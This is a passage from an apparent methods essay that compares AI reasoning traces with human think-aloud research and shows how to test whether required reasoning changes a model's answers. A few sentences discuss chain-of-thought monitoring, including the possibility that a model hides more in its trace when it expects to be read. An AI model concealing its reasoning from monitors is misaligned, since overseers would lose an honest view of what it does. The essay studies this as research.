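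On an easy step, the same model didn't use its own working. One of its problems included 7,967 times 1,000, and the model wrote out the digits and carries. When the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit in the working changed to match, but the product did not. The model had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number, and it copied 7,967 from the question. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason a changed number didn't have the expected effect. Here the trace is much closer to Ericsson and Simon's account of speech, since the model could get the result at once and the written steps only accompanied it. But the steps weren't an accurate report, because they showed the school method while the model copied the number.

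A tester can't tell from the length of a trace which of its steps the model is using. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, estimated which steps were consequential for models in the Qwen3 family on mathematics problems. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. They treated a step as consequential if it changed that chance by more than ten percentage points. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one such step, and fewer responses did on easier problem sets.

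This fits the contrast between the two multiplications, but the measure is limited because each restarted run could still write out the rest of its reasoning. A model that multiplies reliably when it writes out the steps would have a high chance of success from the first line, and no single step would raise that chance much, yet the model might fail if it couldn't write them out. Du and colleagues conclude that larger models and models in thinking mode do better because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their data support a weaker claim, that these models are likely from the outset to solve the problem if they can go on reasoning.

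### Speech or working state

Some researchers treat traces as a kind of verbal report, and *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) does so explicitly. A Q-matrix is a table showing which skills each question in a test requires, and the paper infers those skills from a model's written solutions. It cites Ericsson and Simon and sensibly codes the traces against external criteria, as researchers do with human examinees, instead of accepting them at face value. But it also has the model label its reasoning with the skills involved. That is a Level 3 request by Ericsson and Simon's definition, since a solver would not normally name the skills, and the labelling might change the solution.

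If traces were the kind of speech Ericsson and Simon had in mind, requiring a model to write a trace should slow it down but not change its answers. The requirement plainly does change answers in multi-digit multiplication, though it may not for questions the model can answer at once.

Some people who compare traces to speech are not committed to this prediction. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers likens traces to the kind of thinking out loud in which the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Psychologists have argued about whether human speech does this too. Smagorinsky held that turning thinking into speech takes it to "a new level of articulation" and doubted Ericsson and Simon's evidence that people can think aloud without altering their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon replied in a 1998 article that he was describing speech addressed to other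 people. Smagorinsky's position is the better guide to models on hard tasks, whether or not he was right about people.

Ericsson and Simon were more willing to accept that writing changes thought. They note that many scientists consider writing the most effective way to develop their ideas, because people can criticize and refine a thought once they have written it down. Working on paper is probably the human activity closest to writing a reasoning trace, but the three levels of verbalization were not designed to cover it.

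Levy and colleagues regard the tokens as a computational state, the information a process needs to continue, and reject the comparison with a report altogether. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program gets each number from the ones before it, so that 42 is (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1). It needs the list of earlier numbers, but the list doesn't explain 42, because it shows none of the multiplying and adding. A different program could add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 after reading it. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but would mislead anyone who took the numbers literally. Levy and colleagues conclude that a trace can leave out most of the computation and that its words need not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader.

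On this view, Ericsson and Simon's prediction of no change doesn't apply to long tasks. The prediction is about adding speech to a process that already runs silently, and a model that needs its reasoning trace has no such process.

The first half of Levy and colleagues' argument is hard to dispute, and Ericsson and Simon accepted that human protocols are incomplete too. The idea of private meanings is more speculative. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human language tends to make models use words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues think that in practice it does, though they warn that further training on rewards alone could weaken this tendency. In the multiplication experiment, a written 4 did function as a 4, but this is only weak evidence about other models because the researchers had taught this one to write ordinary digits.

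Even when the words in a model's reasoning have their ordinary meanings, a reader may not be able to tell how a sentence affects the answer. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model working on a geometry problem remarked twice that it might have made an error. Both remarks are clear, but their wording does not show which one mattered. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second, about the coordinates of one point, raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

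A trace can still be both a working state and readable. When a child pencils in a carry, it is part of the calculation, and a teacher can read it. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and others found that when a task is hard enough, models have to reveal their reasoning in the trace, so a monitor can catch them. People's notes vary in how readable they are. In work by Werner and Kaplan that Ericsson and Simon cite, people who described things for their own later use were brief and used private references, and they had to do extra work to make themselves clear to others. Traces may vary in the same way, depending on how developers train the model.

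The working state doesn't have to consist of words either. Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the written digits with special tokens that each carried a whole number as a vector (a list of values), and multiplication accuracy hardly changed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies latent reasoning models, which apply this principle by keeping their reasoning steps as internal numerical states. Asking such a model to put its steps into words as well would be a fair counterpart of Level 2 verbalization. The model would already have a silent process, so the prediction of no change would at least be worth testing.

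### Five setups

According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, asking for content that would not otherwise have arisen can change what happens next. This part of the theory applies almost unchanged to ordinary models. The effect could last longer in a model than in a person, because a reason the model has written down normally remains available for the rest of the task, whereas a person may soon forget one.

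The table applies this to five common arrangements. Its expectations are inferences from the theory and from how models work. Testers should write down their own expectations before looking at results.

| Setup | Nearest human procedure | Expected reactivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that a model writes because of its training | Working on paper; no level fits | None from reading it; a large effect from switching it off on hard tasks | The trace is part of the normal process |
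| A prompt to think step by step | Working on paper, with some Level 3 direction | Large if the task needs many dependent steps, otherwise small | The prompt adds working memory and suggests a method |
| A request to justify each action | Level 3, explaining | Likely, in either direction | Each reason is in the text before the next action |
| A request to report only certain content, such as risks | Level 3, filtering | Likely, towards the content named | The model must look for that content |
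| An explanation after the answer | Retrospective report | None on that answer; possible on later ones | The text comes too late to affect the answer |

In the first setup, which uses a reasoning model, the tester makes no request that could change how the model works. Training has made written reasoning the model's usual way of working, so reading the trace is like looking over the shoulder of someone who always works on paper. If people will use the model this way, running it without reasoning is the intervention, whereas for a psychologist silence is the natural condition.

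A model without this training produces a different kind of text when prompted to think step by step. Korbak and colleagues point out that this reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other writing. A reasoning model's trace is usually under less of this pressure, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Prompted reasoning is therefore closer to talking for an audience. Asking for steps also encourages an orderly method, much as asking people to explain themselves does.

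Such a prompt can change what a model chooses as well as how often it is right. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Liu and others in which models chose between gambles. The models almost always took the gamble with the highest expected value when they reasoned in writing, but without written reasoning their choices were erratic and sometimes ignored the probabilities entirely. A tester therefore can't assume that a model would make the same choice if nobody asked it to reason.

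According to Ku and colleagues, written reasoning gives a model more information to draw on and more computation, but it makes models worse on some tasks. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) separates information from computation by varying the text that a model receives before it answers. The versions include a brief solution, a longer wording of the same solution, and the brief solution padded to the longer one's length with fluent but irrelevant text. The paper concludes that content matters and length does not. Two prompts that produce equally long traces can therefore have different effects, so a tester should compare what the traces contain.

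A request to justify each action is the clearest case of Level 3. A person explaining a sum can keep the running total in their head, but a model has to calculate and explain in the same stream of text. Levy and colleagues suspect that the best notes for calculating may be poor explanations, and vice versa. Explaining could therefore displace useful working, but it could also make the model check things it would have skipped.

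A request for reasons should have less effect if the model already writes them down. Ericsson and Simon apply the same reasoning to a study by Brehmer, in which people predicted a number from the length of a line. Some had to state their rule after every prediction, which made no difference to their performance. Ericsson and Simon think they were probably already thinking in numbers, so the request called for nothing new. A tester can read traces from runs without the request and should expect a small effect if they already include reasons for each action.

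Asking a model to report certain content is different from asking it to report only that content. If a prompt tells a model to note any risk it finds while it works, the model must keep checking for risks, like the drivers who had to report traffic hazards, and this may make it more cautious. If the prompt tells the model to write nothing except risks, the model also can't write down intermediate results, which serve as its working memory. If its behavior then changed, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was looking for risks or losing that memory. A better test allows free reasoning in both conditions and adds the request about risks to one of them.

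The effect of a directed request can wear off in people. Bower and King had people state their current hypothesis before classifying each item in a learning task. This helped on the first problem but not on later ones, perhaps because it led them to ignore irrelevant features at the start. A model that begins each test in a fresh conversation has no earlier problems to learn from, so the effect might recur every time.

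If a model doesn't know it will have to explain its answer, an explanation it writes afterward cannot have changed that answer. Rommetveit and Kvale found that when children knew they would have to describe the differences between two sets of pictures, they described them differently from children who had simply played the game. Ericsson and Simon attribute this to the instruction, which had directed the children's attention from the start. A tester should therefore ask for the explanation only once the answer is complete.

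Explaining can also affect later tasks. In a 1947 study by Hendrix, people who put a principle into words after learning it became worse at applying it to new cases. Something similar could happen to a model whose explanation stays in the conversation, which is another reason to ask for the explanation in a separate copy of the conversation.

The lack of reactivity does not make the explanation accurate. Chalmers notes that if a system does not reason through written text, any chain of thought it produces on request plays no role in how it works, so it is even less clear why the text should reflect what the system did.

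## Comparing people who think aloud with people who work silently

By the late 1980s, many psychologists accepted that thinking aloud slows people down slightly but doesn't otherwise change how they work. Russo and colleagues thought the evidence for this was weaker than it seemed. They counted 14 studies that compared talking with silence and used suitable instructions. Seven made the comparison a main aim, and four of those found some effect. People took longer in three and solved fewer problems in a fixed time in the fourth. The other seven studies found no effect, but they typically tested fewer people on fewer problems, and some reported only accuracy or only time. Russo and colleagues also worried that researchers who found a problem with their protocols might not have published it. In 1989 they reported their own experiment, which included a silent control.

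### Four tasks and 24 students

Each trial in these experiments is scored only as right or wrong, so a test of accuracy needs many trials. Russo and colleagues therefore used only four tasks, chosen because Ericsson and Simon's theory seemed to make different predictions for them.

In the anagram task, students rearranged five letters, such as GORRI, into a word (rigor). In the gambles task, they chose the bet with the higher expected payoff (the chance of winning multiplied by the prize). For example, a .32 chance of $6.90 is worth about $2.21 and a .54 chance of $4.30 is worth about $2.32, so the second bet is slightly better. People can easily say letters and numbers aloud, so thinking aloud should not have changed accuracy on either task.

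The other two tasks were less suited to thinking aloud. In one, students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, working from right to left without returning to an earlier column. The experimenters tracked their eye movements to check this. The students had to hold partial results in memory, and Ericsson and Simon had warned that pausing to voice such results could disrupt a task that already fills short-term memory. The last task was Raven's Progressive Matrices, whose visual patterns people must put into words before they can report them.

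For each task, the experimenters picked 55 problems, using the first 10 for practice and the other 45 for the test. In a pilot, people solved each problem between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, with an overall accuracy of 70 to 75 per cent. This left room to detect either a rise or a fall in accuracy.

Every student did all four tasks, each in a different condition. They worked silently on one task and thought aloud on another. On the remaining two, they worked silently but reported their thoughts after each problem, once while watching a replay of their own eye movements and once with only the problem or only their answer in view. To pair tasks with conditions, Russo and colleagues used a Latin square, an arrangement in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. Four students might have had these pairings:

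| | Addition | Anagrams | Gambles | Raven's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | Silent | Aloud | Report after | Report with replay |
| Student 2 | Aloud | Report after | Report with replay | Silent |
| Student 3 | Report after | Report with replay | Silent | Aloud |
| Student 4 | Report with replay | Silent | Aloud | Report after |

The 24 students made up six such sets of four, so six people did the sums silently and six different people did them aloud. The other tasks were divided the same way. At 45 trials each, six people gave 270 trials for each combination of task and condition.

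When one person goes through several conditions, habits from one can carry over into the next. To reduce this, the students spent the first of their five two-hour sessions practising every reporting method on a separate number puzzle. The method with the replay, however, asked them to "explain why you looked where you looked", which is a Level 3 request. Students solved 75.6 per cent of problems before they used this method in the main sessions and 74.9 per cent afterwards, so using it there seems to have had little lasting effect. But they had all practised it in the first session, so even in the silent condition they had already rehearsed explaining themselves. Russo and colleagues acknowledged that only a different design could rule out an effect.

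Researchers testing a language model can avoid this problem by giving it the same task in both conditions, each time in a fresh conversation. Neither practice nor differences between individuals can then distort the comparison.

### A result the theory did not predict

The times below are averages for correct answers only.

| Task | Prediction for accuracy, as Russo and colleagues read the theory | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Time, silent and aloud |
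|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | At risk, heavy memory load | −.14 | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds (7% longer) |
| Anagrams | Safe | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds (44% longer) |
| Gambles | Safe | +.20 | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds (22% longer) |
| Raven's | Doubtful, pictures need words | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds (7% longer) |

Out of every 100 problems of each type, students who thought aloud got 20 more gambles right than students who worked silently, but 14 fewer sums. They also took longer on all four tasks, though the increase was statistically reliable only for anagrams and gambles, and not for either of the other two tasks on its own.

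Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers could not use the theory to predict which tasks thinking aloud would affect. It affected performance on gambles, which should have been safe under the theory. Raven's matrices, which Russo's team had considered doubtful, were the only task with no reliable change in either accuracy or time.

The theory may deserve a little more credit than this. In their 1980 article, Ericsson and Simon expected people who put pictures into words to work more slowly but reach the same results, which fits the unchanged accuracy on Raven's. They also warned about memory, which fits the loss on addition. Gambles are then the only clear failure among the four tasks. That is still a poor record for a theory meant to save researchers from checking whether thinking aloud changes performance, because nobody could have said beforehand which task would fail.

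The students who talked did better on gambles but took longer, so their gain might partly reflect a trade of speed for accuracy. A trade-off can't explain the loss on addition, where the students who talked were less accurate without being any faster. It doesn't explain the results in general either, because accuracy and time moved in the same direction in only three of the 16 combinations of task and reporting method, and chance would have produced about eight.

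If talking changes which problems people solve, the two average times cover different sets of problems. Students who thought aloud may have solved some harder gambles that the silent students got wrong, and harder gambles probably take longer. Part of the 22 per cent difference could then come from the harder gambles rather than from talking.

### Four possible causes

Russo and colleagues suggested four causes of reactivity after seeing the results, and called the links to particular tasks "merely speculative". Any counterparts in language models are also hypotheses, though a tester could check most of them.

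Talking takes effort because people have to produce the words, keep their voices up, remember the instruction and put their private shorthand into words others can understand. Russo and colleagues supposed that people do this with whatever capacity the task leaves spare. When there isn't enough, they must either take some from the task, which is reactivity, or stop talking, which leaves a gap in the record. This could explain the loss on mental addition. A model doesn't work silently while also producing speech, so it has no close counterpart to this division of attention. A similar trade-off may arise if the tester limits the length of the trace, because words used for explanation then leave fewer for calculation.

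People also hear what they say. Hearing an item spoken helps people remember it about as much whether they or the experimenter says it. Work by Merz suggests that this helps with simple arithmetic when people need to remember partial results. Of the four causes, this has the closest counterpart in models, since everything a model writes becomes part of its input. The effect could be much larger in a model, which may have no other usable copy of a result during a long calculation. To imitate the experiments in which someone else spoke, a tester could give the model partial results written by another model.

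Thinking aloud may help people learn over a series of problems, because it gives them a chance to reflect on their methods and find better ones. Russo and colleagues thought new strategies most likely in tasks such as anagrams and Raven's, where people can try many approaches, but those were the two tasks on which accuracy did not reliably change. People might still have learned to skip unnecessary steps in the gambles task. An experimenter can look for such learning by comparing early trials with late ones. A model that starts each problem in a new conversation can't learn this way, but one that works through a list of problems in a single conversation might, because its earlier reasoning is still in the text.

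Finally, people who think aloud expose their mistakes to an experimenter, which may make them try harder to be right. When judging gambles, a student working in private may estimate instead of doing the tedious work of multiplying chances by prizes. Russo and colleagues considered this a plausible reason for the gain on gambles, the only combination in which accuracy and time both rose reliably. Tetlock and Kim found that people who had to publicly justify their predictions about others' personalities thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately than people who were anonymous. A model might likewise take more care, or hide more, if its prompt or training indicates that someone will read the trace.

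The students who reported only after each problem provide some evidence about these causes. Their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as that of the students who thought aloud, but they worked in silence, so they could not have been affected by hearing themselves during the task. They knew they would have to report, and may have worked more carefully or tried to memorise something to say.

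Extra motivation also makes it unclear which condition is closer to normal behavior. Russo and colleagues pointed out that people outside the laboratory often have good reason to be careful, so the student who talks may resemble them more than the silent student does. The researchers defined reactivity as any change from the silent control, but did not claim that the silent control showed how people ordinarily behave.

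### Six people per condition and an average near zero

The experiment's main weakness is its small sample. The 270 trials in each condition came from only six students, so one student who was bad at sums could add many errors. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in students' overall ability. But each student did each task in only one condition, so the analysis could not separate the effect of talking from a student's particular strength or weakness in that task.

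If students' accuracy on a given task still varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points after the adjustment for overall ability (an assumed figure, not one from the study), the difference between two groups of six would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even if talking had no effect. The 14-point loss on addition would then be within the range that chance usually produces, and the 20-point gain on gambles would be only just outside it. If students varied less, both results would be more convincing.

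In their 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had an average effect close to zero. This is consistent with the 1989 results, because effects that differ by task can cancel out in an average. In the 1989 experiment, Russo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between thinking aloud and silence across all four tasks together, even though thinking aloud improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another.

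Other research gives some support to the idea that effects vary. Older adults in Fox and Charness's research gained from thinking aloud on Raven's matrices but not on other tasks. The gain appeared in two experiments, at 0.73 standard deviations in the first and 0.92 in the second, according to the abstract of *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, which *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* (2010) reprints. The repetition makes chance a less likely explanation. Younger adults did not gain, which fits the lack of a reliable change among Russo and colleagues' students. The effect may therefore depend on the person as well as the task.

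None of this shows that talking improves choices between gambles, which would take a replication with many more people. There is still a case for an empirical check, because an average over dozens of tasks is weak evidence about a task that none of the studies used. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* shows how easy it is to rely on such an average anyway. Physicians in the study thought aloud to a researcher by telephone while working on a diagnosis, while the control group entered ratings online without thinking aloud. The paper acknowledges that this difference could threaten its estimates, then cites a review that found no evidence that thinking aloud alters thought processes. The review makes a large effect less likely but can't rule out an effect among these physicians.

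Russo and colleagues hoped that routine checks would eventually produce a catalogue of tasks with negligible reactivity, so that later researchers could skip the check for those tasks. Model evaluators could build a similar catalogue, but they would have to record the model and the prompt as well as the task.

### Comparing the steps as well as the answers

Two groups can get the same number of answers right using different methods. Russo and colleagues describe a 1989 study of consumer choice by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud did not affect which product people chose. But people who thought aloud organised their choice more around product features, such as price, and less around brands. Biehal and Chakravarti inferred this partly from a second choice, for which everyone gave a verbal protocol, so their evidence about the first choice was indirect.

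The best process measures are ones that an experimenter can record in both conditions without asking for a report. According to Ericsson and Simon, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used such a measure to compare seven people who thought aloud with 64 who worked silently on the same two logic proof problems. For each person, they had a search tree of every step tried, including dead ends. Both groups explored essentially the same parts of the tree with about the same relative frequencies, and found the proof about equally often.

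This is a more demanding test than comparing scores, because talking could have changed the search in many ways without changing the number of proofs. But seven people are too few to detect moderate differences. Also, different investigators collected the silent data, at Yale, so the groups may have differed in ways that offset an effect of talking.

Ericsson also compared talking and silent groups on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. The groups did not differ in how they reached subgoals, such as completing the top row, or in the structure of their search trees. But the talking group made more moves at first, which suggests that the silent group planned further ahead.

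Talking may not have been the reason the think-aloud subjects planned less. The two conditions were separate experiments, and only the silent subjects sat alone and typed their moves. Typed moves may have felt harder to take back, which would encourage planning, and the experimenter's presence may also have had an effect. A better design would have had everyone type their moves with an experimenter in the room, and asked only half of them to think aloud. The study doesn't show that talking reduced planning, but it gives little reason to rule that out.

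In a thesis on the Tower of Hanoi, Hallgren examined another possible confound, the extra time that talking takes. Eighty-four students thought aloud, gave reasons for their moves or stayed silent. Half of each group worked at their own speed, and the other half had to wait at least seven seconds between moves. If talking helps only by slowing people down, silent students who had to wait should benefit too. The students who gave reasons made fewer unnecessary moves than either other group, in line with the earlier studies of that puzzle.

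Ericsson and Simon wrote in 1998 that researchers had found no changes in the sequence of thoughts when people were properly instructed just to voice them. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* supports this claim. It compared verbal protocols with a computer's record of the information people looked up, and found that talking affected how long people took but not the amount or pattern of their search, or the accuracy of their judgments. Biehal and Chakravarti's result is harder to reconcile with the claim, unless their instructions or their indirect measure was flawed.

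Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, assessed process more simply, by whether talking changed which problems people found hard. They had 640 people think aloud and 60 work silently on the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). On the same problems, the silent group solved 53 per cent and the think-aloud group solved 49 per cent (*p* = .067). The think-aloud group also took longer, 125.1 seconds against 117.7.

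To compare difficulty, the researchers correlated the share of people who solved each problem across groups of equal size. The correlation was .83 between two groups who thought aloud and .79 between a think-aloud group and the silent one, a difference well within chance. Thinking aloud therefore did not noticeably change the relative difficulty of the problems. It may still have made all of them slightly harder, and a loss of four points may not be negligible.

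The comparison of accuracy also involves fewer people than the total of 700 suggests. The silent participants did only three of the 20 sets of problems, and 32 people thought aloud on each set, so at most 96 of the 640 people who thought aloud can have contributed to it.

Wurgaft and colleagues also discarded about 22 per cent of the think-aloud trials because the person said nothing relevant on that trial or on at least half of their trials. They could not apply the same rule to people who were not asked to speak. Dropping these trials would make talking look more helpful than it was if people fell silent on problems they couldn't solve, and more harmful if they fell silent because they saw the answer at once. A test of models can be biased in the same way if the tester discards runs in which the model failed to write the required reasoning but keeps every run from the other condition. It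 is safer to also report the result with all runs included.

For a model that acts on a computer, the log of its actions is the nearest thing to a search tree. Even if the model wrote no reasoning, the log records which files it opened, which commands it ran and in what order. A tester can compare these logs even when the final results are the same.

### Keeping the rest of the situation the same

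Some recent checks lack a proper silent control. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* compared two separate studies, only one of which used thinking aloud. Participants in one study at first seemed to do ten points better, but when the comparison included only the questions that both studies had asked, the gap shrank to four points and was no longer significant (*p* = .458). The paper concludes that thinking aloud did not affect performance. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and a nonsignificant difference does not show that thinking aloud had no effect.

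Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger check in *Tell Us What You Really Think*. They wanted to know whether people who do well on a test of reflection actually reflect. Each of the test's ten questions invites a quick wrong answer. One asks what place you would be in if you passed the person in second place in a race. The answer is second, but many people think of first.

The researchers recruited 99 people on a university campus and randomly assigned 47 to think aloud and 52 to a control group. They instructed the think-aloud participants not to plan or explain what they said, and to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself". Everyone answered the same questions, in the same order, at a table with a researcher. If the control group had worked alone, any difference could have come from the researcher's presence, as in the 8-puzzle study.

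Byrd and colleagues detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of correct answers or tempting wrong answers. But with groups of this size, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was somewhat more than half a standard deviation, so they may have missed a smaller effect.

After each answer, everyone had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. Participants could have inferred from this question that the obvious answer might be a trap, which could have made the silent group more reflective and hidden a difference between the groups. Scores did not rise over the course of the test, which is some evidence against this, but the questions came in a fixed order, so the later ones may have been harder.

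The check on answers also doesn't fully cover what Byrd and colleagues used the recordings for. They found that 80.2 per cent of correct answers in the think-aloud group involved reflection, which included saying a reason for or against an answer. Talking could have prompted people to put reasons into words without changing their final answers. Both groups responded to the question about tempting answers, which might have helped here, but Byrd and colleagues reported the two groups' responses together. Comparing them would have shown whether the silent group considered the tempting answers as often as the think-aloud group.

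Byrd and colleagues then repeated the think-aloud condition online with 102 people but no silent control group. The recordings gave broadly similar results to those in the first study, but these participants were recruited differently and spoke to a computer instead of a researcher. The first study is a reason to expect little reactivity in the second, but testing for it would have required a new silent group.

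## Comparing a model with its reasoning off, limited and unrestricted

Switching off a model's reasoning also removes its working memory, so comparing its answers with reasoning off and on shows how much they depend on written reasoning. An evaluator can set up this comparison in several ways, and each changes something besides the amount of reasoning.

### Five silent controls

| Control | What the tester does | What else may change |
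|---|---|---|
| Built-in switch | Turns reasoning off with the developer's own setting | Habits the model learned for each mode; sometimes its standing instructions |
| Forced empty block | Opens and closes the reasoning section with nothing in it | The model may never have met an empty section in training |
| Token limit | Cuts the trace off at a set length and asks for an answer | The reasoning stops mid-thought, and a stop message may hurry the model |
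| Low-effort setting | Asks for as little reasoning as the provider allows | Some reasoning usually remains, and the prompt may change |
| Different model | Uses a model that writes no trace | The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training |

A different model is the weakest control, because training can change a model's answers even when it writes no reasoning. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested versions of the OLMo-3 model from successive stages of training and let none of them reason. The base model took "some" to mean "not all" 75.6 per cent of the time. After training on reasoning traces, the model did so 39.7 per cent of the time. A tester who compared the base model with the finished reasoning model would wrongly attribute that drop to the reasoning.

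Comparing a reasoning model with a second model is more useful when there is also a control with the same weights as the reasoning model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models as usual, the same models forced to answer immediately, and the ordinary models they were trained from. The difference between an ordinary model and a reasoning model forced to answer immediately shows the effect of the extra training alone.

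If a model has a built-in switch for reasoning, using it is usually the best choice. In the Qwen3 models, the switch changes the input only by adding an empty reasoning block. In Magistral-Small, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) turns reasoning on, so the comparison also changes the instructions. Testers should also keep the sampling settings, which control how random the output is, the same in both conditions, as Kou and colleagues did. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran Qwen3 32B at a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without, which could account for a small part of any difference.

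Many reasoning models have no switch to turn reasoning off, and for most of these Kou and colleagues forced an empty reasoning block. Some models did badly with reasoning off, including Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which gave the same answer to nearly every question. Its apparent change with reasoning was therefore measured against a rote response. A tester can spot this problem by checking whether a model's answers vary with the question when reasoning is off.

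Reasoning often can't be turned off in a closed model, which leaves a low-effort setting as the only option. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, cannot be set below 128 tokens of reasoning. Even that small amount may affect results differently from no reasoning. In one of the models Kou and colleagues tested, 128 tokens had a larger effect than any other amount they tried.

Even with reasoning off, a model can still work through a problem in its visible answer. Qwen3-32B with reasoning off took "some" to mean "not all" 65.4 per cent of the time. When a prompt asked it to reason step by step in its answer, the figure fell to 46.2 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent with reasoning on. Kou and colleagues normally prevented this by asking for only the letter of the chosen option, but Claude Opus 4.8, with its reasoning off, still replied in prose without a letter 8.1 per cent of the time. A stricter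 method is to begin the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the answer must come next. The tester should use the same format with reasoning on and off, since asking for only a letter could also change the answer.

### From "some" to "not all"

If someone says "Some boys play", a listener usually concludes that not all of them do. The sentence would still be true if every boy played, but a speaker who knew that would normally have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. The pragmatic reading of "some" is "some but not all", and the literal reading is "at least one, possibly all". Similarly, people often take "A or B" to mean "A or B, but not both".

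Kou and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the models would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play." Yes is the pragmatic answer and no is the literal one. They chose such sentences because both readings are legitimate. A change in the answer therefore means that the model interpreted the speaker differently, rather than that it got better or worse, as it would in arithmetic. A test of accuracy would miss this change in interpretation.

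Their measure, *R*, is the share of pragmatic answers. Each model answered each item three times in each condition. If *r*ᵢ is the share of its answers to item *i* that were pragmatic, then for a set of *n* items

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

The effect of reasoning is *R* with unrestricted reasoning minus *R* with reasoning off, in percentage points. A negative effect means the model became more literal. Answers that chose neither option don't count towards *R*, so Kou and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't require interpreting the reply. They supplied the start of the answer and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two options.

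| Model | Comparison | Change on "some" | Change on "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Switch off and on | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Switch off and on | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low and high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal and high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Switch off and on | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Switch off and on | +16.9 | +4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off and a 16,000-token budget | +21.2 | +10.6 |

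The main tests of the open models (those with public weights) used only 26 to 33 items per word, so the intervals are wide. For "some" in Qwen3-8B, the 95 per cent interval for the fall is 16.7 to 41.0 points. Kou and colleagues repeated the test with 300 items per word and found falls of 37.7 points in Qwen3-8B and 55.6 in Qwen3-32B, so small samples do not explain the effect.

Much of the difference between two of the controls in the small set was probably noise. In that set, the fall in Qwen3-8B was 28.2 points with the switch as the baseline and 39.7 with a forced empty block. In the larger set, the two baselines were 38.8 and 35.8 per cent pragmatic respectively, a much smaller gap in the opposite direction.

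Of 40 open models, 30 became reliably more literal on "some", "or" or both. Four moved the other way, one shifted in only one answer format, and five showed no reliable change. A model could count as more literal on either word, and Kou and colleagues did not correct for these two chances, but chance alone would produce only about two more-literal models in 40. The models are not independent, since many belong to the same families, and their silent controls differed, but 30 is still too many to dismiss.

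Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points. In one item, someone asked whether they want a new challenge replies that they have been bored at work. The more literal readings of "some" and "or" therefore don't reflect a general loss of the ability to understand what people mean.

### Short and long reasoning had opposite effects

Kou and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at several lengths. The changes below are all relative to reasoning off.

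| Limit on reasoning | Change on "some" | Change on "or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| No limit in practice | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A little reasoning more than doubled the pragmatic readings of "some", from 29.5 to 66.7 per cent, while long reasoning nearly eliminated them. A tester who compared no reasoning with 128 tokens of reasoning would conclude that reasoning makes this model more sensitive to what speakers mean. Comparing no reasoning with unrestricted reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion, and comparing it with 512 tokens might show almost no effect on "some". A comparison of only two settings can therefore mislead testers about reasoning in general, even if its result is correct for those settings.

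The standard message that stops Qwen3's reasoning at the limit could have caused some of this. It begins "Considering the limited time by the user", which might encourage a hasty reply. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the 1,024-token condition without the message, keeping only the marker that closes the reasoning. The fall on "some" was 24.4 points without the message and 21.8 with it, so the message made little difference at that length.

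To see where the measurement changes within a trace, the researchers let the model reason without interruption, saved the trace, and cut it at a series of points from 32 to 2,048 tokens. At each cut, they closed the reasoning section and asked for an answer. Unlike a token limit, which produces a new trace each time, this truncated-trace method follows a single run. An experimenter cannot do the same with a person, who will remember the first interruption when the next one comes.

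In the 300-item set, Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings of "some" rose from 35.8 per cent with an empty trace to 52.0 per cent after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1 per cent by the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's pragmatic readings only fell, mostly after the first 128 tokens. Kou and colleagues call the pattern "entertain, then cancel", meaning the model considers the pragmatic reading and later rejects it.

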